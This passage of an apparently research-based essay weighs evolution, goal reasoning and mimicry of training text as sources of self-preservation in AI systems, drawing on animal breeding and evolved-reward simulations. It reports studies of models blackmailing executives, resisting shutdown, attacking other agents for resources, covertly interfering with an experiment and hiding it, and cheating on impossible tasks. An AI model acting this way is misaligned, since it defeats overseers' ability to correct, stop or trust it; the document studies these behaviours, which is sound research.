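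When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially. In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

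Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" lowered GPT-4o's rate of attack to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence made no difference, a drop that large would still happen about 4 per cent of the time. Because the comparison included eight models, the result is only suggestive.

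Masumori and Ikegami's prompt contained many reminders of survival, but no instruction to survive. They told the agents that they would die without energy and that they could kill others to get it. They also gave each agent its age as a number of steps survived, and asked it to describe its thoughts and feelings. The most natural continuation of this text would be about staying alive. In preliminary trials, they found similar behaviour with milder words than "kill", but the rest of the prompt still described a struggle for life.

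Mimicry explains these results better than instrumental reasoning does. An agent with no goal has no instrumental reason to survive or reproduce. The sentence about a game also made GPT-4o less aggressive, the opposite of what we would expect if it had guessed that the world was a game whose object was to last as long as possible. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of survival strategies that evolution refined, and that models absorb these strategies when they learn to predict text.

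Masumori and Ikegami also gave agents the task of fetching treasure from beyond a poisonous area, and warned them in the prompt that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied 100 per cent of the time on a safe route and 33.3 per cent of the time on the poisonous one. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as a survival instinct that overrode the task. But an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure would have had no reason to set out, even if it cared only about the treasure.

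### Changing the text about AI

A more direct way to test for mimicry is to control a model's training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several small language models from scratch, changing only what that text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. Two more learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent artificial documents added, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

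The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. The misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, went against what the developers wanted but would be useful for many goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
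|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI cut misaligned choices by about a third on the first set of questions and by nearly half on the second. This is the most direct evidence that text about AI contributes to such behaviour, because the change removed a suspected cause. The other results are harder to interpret. Extra stories about bad AI had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the rest. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's score of 45 per cent doesn't show a tendency to misbehave.

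The filter also left in everything people have written about their own fear of death. The misaligned choices that remained after filtering could come from that writing, from reasoning about goals, or from mistakes by a small model. The questions covered flattery, deception and other faults as well as self-preservation. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions measure a tendency, not what a model would do with real tools, and they could afford to train each version only once.

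### What post-training adds and leaves in place

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, and the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose it 9 per cent of the time, so post-training had not erased what the models learned earlier. But the model that had read extra stories about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one, which would not be expected if models simply copied what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

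Anthropic ran similar experiments on larger models to find out why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong things, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or post-training might not have covered situations like the test, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. At the time, nearly all of Claude's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test it acted on its own with access to email.

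To test this, they trained models on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was about blackmail, but training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have learned how to respond to it from reports of the original experiment.

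Anthropic said it thought Claude had first picked up the behaviour from online writing about evil AI systems that try to protect themselves, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That claim goes further than the experiments show. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing bad ones, and good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad ones hadn't caused it. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues is better evidence about causes, although it was far smaller and wasn't tested for blackmail.

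Another result from Kutasov and colleagues suggests that the behaviour came from the model's general picture of how an AI character acts. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations very like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, it fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas rather than facing them itself, worked equally well. If the models had only learned to misbehave in one kind of situation, training on that situation should have helped more.

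Kutasov and colleagues also continued training with rewards and found that misbehaviour kept falling, even in a model that had not been trained on the extra documents. They conclude that rewards did not cause the problem. But they used training environments aimed at harmlessness, where we would expect rewards to help. A drive to finish tasks would more likely come from rewards for solving maths and programming problems, which this comparison didn't test. OpenAI and xAI had trained o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 heavily in that way, and these models resisted shutdown most in Palisade's study. But they were also the most capable models in the study, so we can't tell whether their training or their capability was responsible.

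### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model while it decides. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched for patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They then recorded its activity as it processed the stories and calculated, for example:

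desperate pattern = average activity for stories about desperation − average activity across all the emotions

The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In messages where a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number changed.

To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened them, which they call steering. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase, the model told the whole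 company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The effect of desperation suggests that something modelled on human emotion contributed to the choice to blackmail. The emails and instructions were the same in every condition, so a system that only calculated how to protect its goal would have had the same reasons for and against blackmail each time. The outburst of anger looks even less like calculation, though strong steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

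But the "desperate" pattern doesn't look like an instinct for survival. It also became active when the model kept failing an impossible programming task that didn't threaten its existence, and strengthening the pattern made the model more likely to cheat on such tasks. Each emotion's pattern becomes active when that emotion matters in the current passage, even if the emotion belongs to another character. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern was active first while the model read the executive's pleas to keep his affair quiet, and later while it considered its own position.

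Anthropic says the model inherited these patterns from pretraining, and that post-training changed when they become active. In Sonnet 4.5, for instance, post-training strengthened the "gloomy" and "reflective" patterns and weakened the "enthusiastic" one. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

### Other motives in the models of 2026

The original blackmail test is no longer very informative about Anthropic's newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in it, and Anthropic applied its new methods to the models that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was also close to zero, but Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar ones. A model can therefore get a low score because it has learned to handle one test.

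In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in models from six companies. In one scenario, a research agent was concerned for a model's welfare and had objected to an experiment its team was about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Several other models also interfered without permission, but nearly always told the team. Nobody was threatening to replace the agent, so it did not need a motive of self-preservation to act against its instructions.

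Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates because they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, which relates to their task rather than their survival.

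### How much each explanation accounts for

A tendency to finish tasks, together with unclear priorities, explains nearly all of the shutdown resistance in the maths test. The models had conflicting instructions, and their tendency to finish tasks led them to keep working rather than allow the shutdown. Once the task was over, they no longer resisted, even when threatened with being wiped. Neither factor is enough to explain the blackmail, which continued despite explicit warnings, or the attacks in a world where the models had no task.

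Mimicry best explains the behaviour in the simulated world and probably explains much of the blackmail, since the character's name, stories about other AI systems and emotional patterns from pretraining all changed how models behaved in Anthropic's tests. Mimicry can also combine with reasoning about goals. A model may pick up the idea of an AI that fights for its mission from its training text, get the mission from its instructions, and correctly infer that being replaced would end that mission. Experiments that change only the training text or only the instructions can weaken such behaviour without showing how much each contributed.

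The case for trained-in goals is strongest for task completion, because developers reward models for completing tasks and models differ so much from one company to another. None of these experiments gives good evidence that a model values survival for its own sake. But they can't rule out a weak preference for survival, since a model that almost always obeys clear instructions would rarely show it.

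## Experiments and formal tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers can retrain a language model on different text and see whether it still resists shutdown, but they can't rerun human evolution without predators or thieves. They mostly have to infer the history of a human desire from how it works now. They can do more with animals, which they can breed, and with simulated agents, whose rewards and ancestry they control.

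### What counts as evidence of an adaptation

In 1966 the biologist George Williams argued for calling a trait an adaptation only if it solves a problem too well for chance to be a likely explanation. Biologists call this special design. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists its signs as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. Each further feature that helps solve the same problem makes it less likely that the trait arose by chance or is a byproduct of something else.

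The suffocation alarm meets this standard well because it responds quickly to one particular danger. The dread of not existing is a weaker fit, since it's hard to name a problem it solves that more specific fears don't already solve.

Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, also count a trait's presence in every member of a species as a sign of special design. This is weak evidence by itself. Everybody has a navel, but Buss and colleagues point out that it is only a by-product of the umbilical cord.

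Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 that biologists were too ready to invent a use for every trait. They compared such biologists to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought that noses were made to hold up spectacles. Gould (1997) recalled in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* that their main example came from the basilica of San Marco in Venice. Its domes rest on arches, leaving tapering triangular spaces called spandrels. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit them beautifully, but the builders didn't put up the arches to make room for mosaics.

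Buss and colleagues agree that careless storytelling is bad science, but say that explanations based on by-products, learning or culture can be just as careless. They ask whether each explanation is precise, fits what biologists know about evolution, makes new predictions, accounts for the evidence more simply than its rivals, and proposes a mechanism that could solve the problem. Anyone who calls a trait a by-product should also say which adaptation it accompanies and why.

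The suggestion that dread of death is a by-product can meet that last demand, since it specifies both the alarm responses and the learning that would connect them to the idea of dying. It also predicts that people with weak alarm responses will dread death less. S.M. fits this prediction, but she is only one person.

### Why measuring selection today is not enough

It might seem easier to check whether people with a certain desire have more children. Animal breeders use a simple equation to work out what follows from such a difference:

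response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the parents' average minus the whole population's average. Heritability in this equation is the share of the variation that reliably passes from parents to offspring. The response is how much the average changes in one generation.

Suppose a herd scores 50 on average in a test of boldness, and a breeder breeds only from animals that average 55. The selection differential is 5. If heritability is 0.4, the response is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the next generation should average 52. The other 3 points came from things the parents don't pass on, such as a good upbringing. Ten generations at the same rate would raise the average by 20 points, though in practice the rate usually falls as the breeder uses up the heritable variation.

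The equation predicts the next generation's score, but to explain how the herd came to score 50, we would need the heritability and the selection differential for every earlier generation, and nobody recorded them. Buss and colleagues make a related point about the fear of snakes. Cars and electrical outlets are now far more dangerous to city dwellers than snakes are, so a survey of who survives in a modern city would do almost nothing to explain why people learn to fear snakes so easily.

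The method fails for a desire that everyone has to the same degree. Parents and non-parents then have the same average level of the desire, so the selection differential and the response are both zero, however strongly selection favoured the desire in the past.

### Smith's matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith thinks that evolutionary psychologists can't recover this history at all. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), she argues that they would have to show three things about any mechanism in the modern mind:

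- It corresponds to a mechanism that selection favoured in our ancestors.
- It descends from that ancestral mechanism.
- It still has the same function.

She calls this the matching problem, and in a 2020 article for ProSocial World she described it as impossible to resolve. Resentment illustrates the difficulty. Bones and stone tools don't show whether people a hundred thousand years ago had a specialised mechanism for responding to ill will. They might instead have had a general ability to learn, and each generation might have developed resentment anew because people keep treating one another badly.

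ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?* replies that an untestable claim might still be true, and that Smith's doubts about specialised mechanisms don't make a general learning system more likely. Both points are correct, but neither helps decide between the two explanations.

Comparing species is more useful. If related species share a detailed mechanism, their common ancestor probably had it too. Li and colleagues used this kind of comparison to match the cat's broken sweet-receptor gene to the working version in other mammals. Chimpanzees take revenge on thieves, but this is weaker evidence that humans and chimpanzees inherited resentment from a common ancestor, because chimpanzees may have learned the behavior.

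Smith's requirement that the function be the same is also too strict for a claim about origins. Buss and colleagues point out that if a species of bird stopped flying, biologists would still have to mention flight to explain its feathers. Smith's objection is strongest for attitudes that no other animal clearly has, such as the dread of one's own death or the belief that one has free will, because there is nothing to compare them with.

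### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeders can directly observe selection changing an animal's motives. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues began breeding farmed silver foxes for calmness around people, starting with 30 males and 100 females. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* estimates that the team let about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breed in each generation.

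By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the foxes were extremely tame, according to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked people as puppies do. The researchers didn't train them and allowed them only brief contact with humans. They also bred a second line for aggression. In the 1970s, they gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos to test whether pups learned their behaviour from their mothers. These experiments confirmed that the difference between the lines had a genetic basis.

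The breeders never selected for intelligence, but in 2005 Brian Hare and his colleagues found that the tame foxes were unusually good at reading human gestures. In the experiments, described in Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?*, a person hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed and looked at that bowl. Eleven young foxes from the tame line found the food as often as eleven puppies did. Hare's team also compared tame foxes with foxes not bred for tameness. Both groups followed the gesture more often than chance would predict, but the tame foxes followed it more often.

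Hare and his colleagues concluded that the skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. Another of their tests suggests how this might work. Tame and ordinary foxes, 17 of each, chose between two toys after a person had touched one of them. The tame foxes tended to choose that toy, but the ordinary foxes did not. When an object rather than a person moved the toy, the groups did not differ significantly. The ordinary foxes may have understood people nearly as well but been too wary to show it.

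The fox experiment supports Zador and LeCun's view that a drive can change without selection for intelligence. It also suggests that a change in motivation can affect the results of an ability test. If an experimenter bred agents for tameness and found that they solved more problems, she would have to check whether they had become cleverer or just more willing to try.

Selection for tameness can also leave other drives unchanged. The review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a similar experiment with red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Birds bred to be less afraid of humans became calmer and explored less, but they were as motivated as before to perch and to bathe in dust. We would expect this if animals have many separate drives, as Kirkpatrick and Navarrete argued about self-preservation.

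### What the critics of the fox experiment dispute

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur farmer on Prince Edward Island holding a calm fox. Some of the friendliness therefore existed before Belyaev began, and his breeding made it much more common. Popular accounts often say instead that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations.

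Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, disputes this. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she acknowledges that some of the original farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but says they made up less than 10 per cent.

Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears, white patches and curled tails, which are part of what biologists call the domestication syndrome. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of the tame line and 1 per cent of the unselected line. Ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that tamer foxes within the tame line were more likely to have white patches. Since each line had few breeding animals, chance could have made a trait common in one and not the other.

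*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published comment, accepts some of Lord and colleagues' points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for the syndrome too strict. Neither side's argument undermines the main result about behaviour, and Lord and colleagues call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics. But the experiment is better evidence that selection can strengthen an existing inclination than that it can create a new one in ten generations.

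Any experiment on selection, including one with AI systems, has to account for chance differences between lines. If an experimenter compares one selected line with one unselected line, she can't tell how much of the difference comes from selection. She needs several independent lines of each kind to see how much lines differ when she treats them alike.

### Simulated agents with inherited rewards

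Simulations let researchers watch drives evolve. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman published one of the earliest examples, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated creatures inherited a way of judging situations as good or bad, and learned during their lives to bring about the good ones. The researchers did not specify what the creatures should value. Creatures with useful values lived to reproduce, and the others tended to die out. Populations that could both learn and evolve were more likely to last to the end of the simulation than populations that could do only one.

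Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards an agent should have to become as fit as possible, given a measure of fitness and a range of environments. They call the answer the optimal reward function. One of their experiments shows that it need not resemble the measure of fitness.

In that experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water contributed nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. The best one punished the agent for being thirsty as well as for being hungry:

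reward when hungry and thirsty = −0.05

reward when hungry but not thirsty = −0.01

thirst penalty = −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04

Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on fitness penalized thirst itself, although avoiding thirst was useful only because it let the agents eat. If the penalty was too large, the agents avoided thirst at the expense of eating. The experiment is a small working model of how selection can turn something merely useful into a final goal.

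Curiosity can emerge in a similar way. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes another experiment, in which agents could open boxes. In one version, the boxes contained food only during the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions rewarded opening boxes from the beginning, so the agents already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

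### Why limited agents need separate drives

A perfect planner would have drunk the water even if it didn't dislike thirst, because it would have seen that it couldn't eat otherwise. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that rewards that differ from the designer's real goal help because agents have limits, such as being unable to plan far ahead.

Suppose an agent can plan only three moves ahead. It has to walk two squares to reach water, drink, and then walk six more squares to reach food. If it gets a reward only for eating, every plan it can consider is worth 0, so it has no reason to set off. A reward of 0.1 for drinking gives it a reason, because it can reach the water and drink in three moves. An agent that could plan ten moves ahead would complete the trip without the extra reward.

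If this is right, selection should give separate drives to animals that can't foresee the consequences of their actions, and those drives should matter less as an agent's foresight improves. Researchers could test this by evolving the same agents with different planning limits. A highly capable AI system might then need no separate drive to survive, though it could still have a reason to protect itself to finish its work.

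Singh and colleagues' agents didn't reproduce. The researchers defined fitness and searched for the rewards that produced the most of it, so their results show which drives selection would favour, but not whether selection would produce them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection. Its simulated agents inherit their rewards from a parent and learn during their lives. Their age and energy determine when they reproduce and die, so the researchers don't need to rank them by fitness. Starting from random rewards, the populations evolved to find food rewarding. Some also evolved to dislike movement, which uses energy, but others evolved to like it so much that they foraged inefficiently.

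The agents in that simulation could inherit only rewards for food and movement, so a general wish to survive could not have evolved. To learn whether selection would favour such a wish over a collection of narrower drives, researchers would have to let agents inherit a reward for continuing to exist and see whether it spread.

### A design that varies all three causes

Existing experiments mostly change one possible cause at a time. Tice and colleagues varied a model's training text, and Google DeepMind's researchers varied whether the task was finished when the shutdown came. A more decisive experiment would use one learning system and vary three things, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

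- Selection for persistence: in half of the populations, the researchers copy the systems that stay running longest. In the other half, they copy the same number at random.
- Length of goals: some systems get goals that end after a few steps, while others add up their results over the whole of a long run.
- Human text: some systems learn from human writing, and others learn only from records of simulated worlds without people.

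Comparing all eight combinations would show how the causes work together. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that systems without selection for persistence block a shutdown this often:

| | No human text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Short goals | 2% | 12% |
| Long goals | 22% | 50% |

Human text adds 10 percentage points when goals are short, and long goals add 20 when there is no text. If both effects were added to the 2 per cent baseline, systems with both would block shutdown 32 per cent of the time. The invented figure is 50 per cent, so the other 18 points come from the combination. One explanation would be that the systems get the idea of resisting from the text and a reason to resist from the long goal.

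If the systems lost rewards by being shut down during training, they could learn to avoid the off switch by trial and error. To test whether they would avoid it through reasoning, the researchers would have to tell them how the switch works and use it only in the final test. The researchers should also copy only systems that do equally well at their tasks. Otherwise, selecting for persistence might also select for ability, and more able systems might resist shutdown more often simply because they found a way to.

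The final test should include shutdowns in different situations:

- in the middle of a task
- after the task is finished
- when an identical copy will take over the work
- when staying on would damage the system's own goal

A system that protects itself only to reach its goal should resist shutdown mainly when it is in the middle of a task and nobody can take over. One that values running for its own sake should resist in all four situations, if it can. If the researchers selected for the number of copies instead of how long each system ran, they might get systems as expendable as honeybee workers, which the test with a copy could reveal.

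Each combination would need several independently trained systems, for the same reason fox breeders need several lines. Running one system 10,000 times gives a precise estimate for that system but doesn't show how much another system with the same training would differ. Five systems or populations per combination would mean 40 in all, which would be affordable for small simulated agents but extremely expensive for the largest language models.

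Even with enough money, researchers would face two problems. A system that had never learned from human text might reason too poorly to see why shutdown matters. If it didn't resist, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the motive or the intelligence. They could reduce this problem by removing only text about people and machines fighting to survive, but other human writing might still supply the motive.

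Selecting capable systems for persistence is also dangerous, so researchers would have to use weak systems, from which they may learn little about capable ones.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about self-preservation, resentment and attitudes to free will. The table describes what an agent would do if its motivation came entirely from one source, though in practice the sources may combine.

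| Motivation | Natural selection | Reasoning from goals | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Continues when no task is left; responds most to dangers that ancestors faced | Stops when the goal is complete or a successor can complete it | Changes with experience, training text or the character that the agent plays |
| Resentment | Retaliates against ill will even when it gains nothing | Retaliates only when that should improve later treatment | Depends on how other people, or the characters in its training text, respond to insults |
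| Attitudes to free will | Gives up rewards for choices that bring no benefit; sees wrongdoers as freer than they were | Treats options as open while deciding; pays only for useful ones | Ideas about freedom differ with culture, language or training text |

Researchers can already use language models to test all three predictions about learning, by changing only the training text. They can compare people from different cultures, but they can't raise a child without any culture.

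Researchers can already test the predictions about reasoning and self-preservation, as Google DeepMind's experiment showed. Retaliation needs a cleaner test, because the pricing algorithms learned by trial and error. Researchers could instead give a planner the rules of a repeated game and see whether it retaliates the first time another player cheats, and whether it stops retaliating in the final round.

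Researchers can test selection for self-preservation only in simple simulated agents. They could also test whether a taste for retaliation spreads through a simulated population when other agents can see who has it, as Frank's theory predicts. They can't yet test whether selection would produce resentment in Strawson's sense, because the agents would have to understand one another's intentions and care about them.

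The predictions about selection and free will are the hardest to test. An experimenter could evolve agents and see whether they give up food to have more options, much as psychologists tested pigeons' preference for choice. But this wouldn't show whether the agents *believed* they were free, and Lloyd's test has the same problem. A system trained on human writing can describe its beliefs but may only be repeating what people say about free will, while a system that has never learned from human writing can't yet describe its beliefs.
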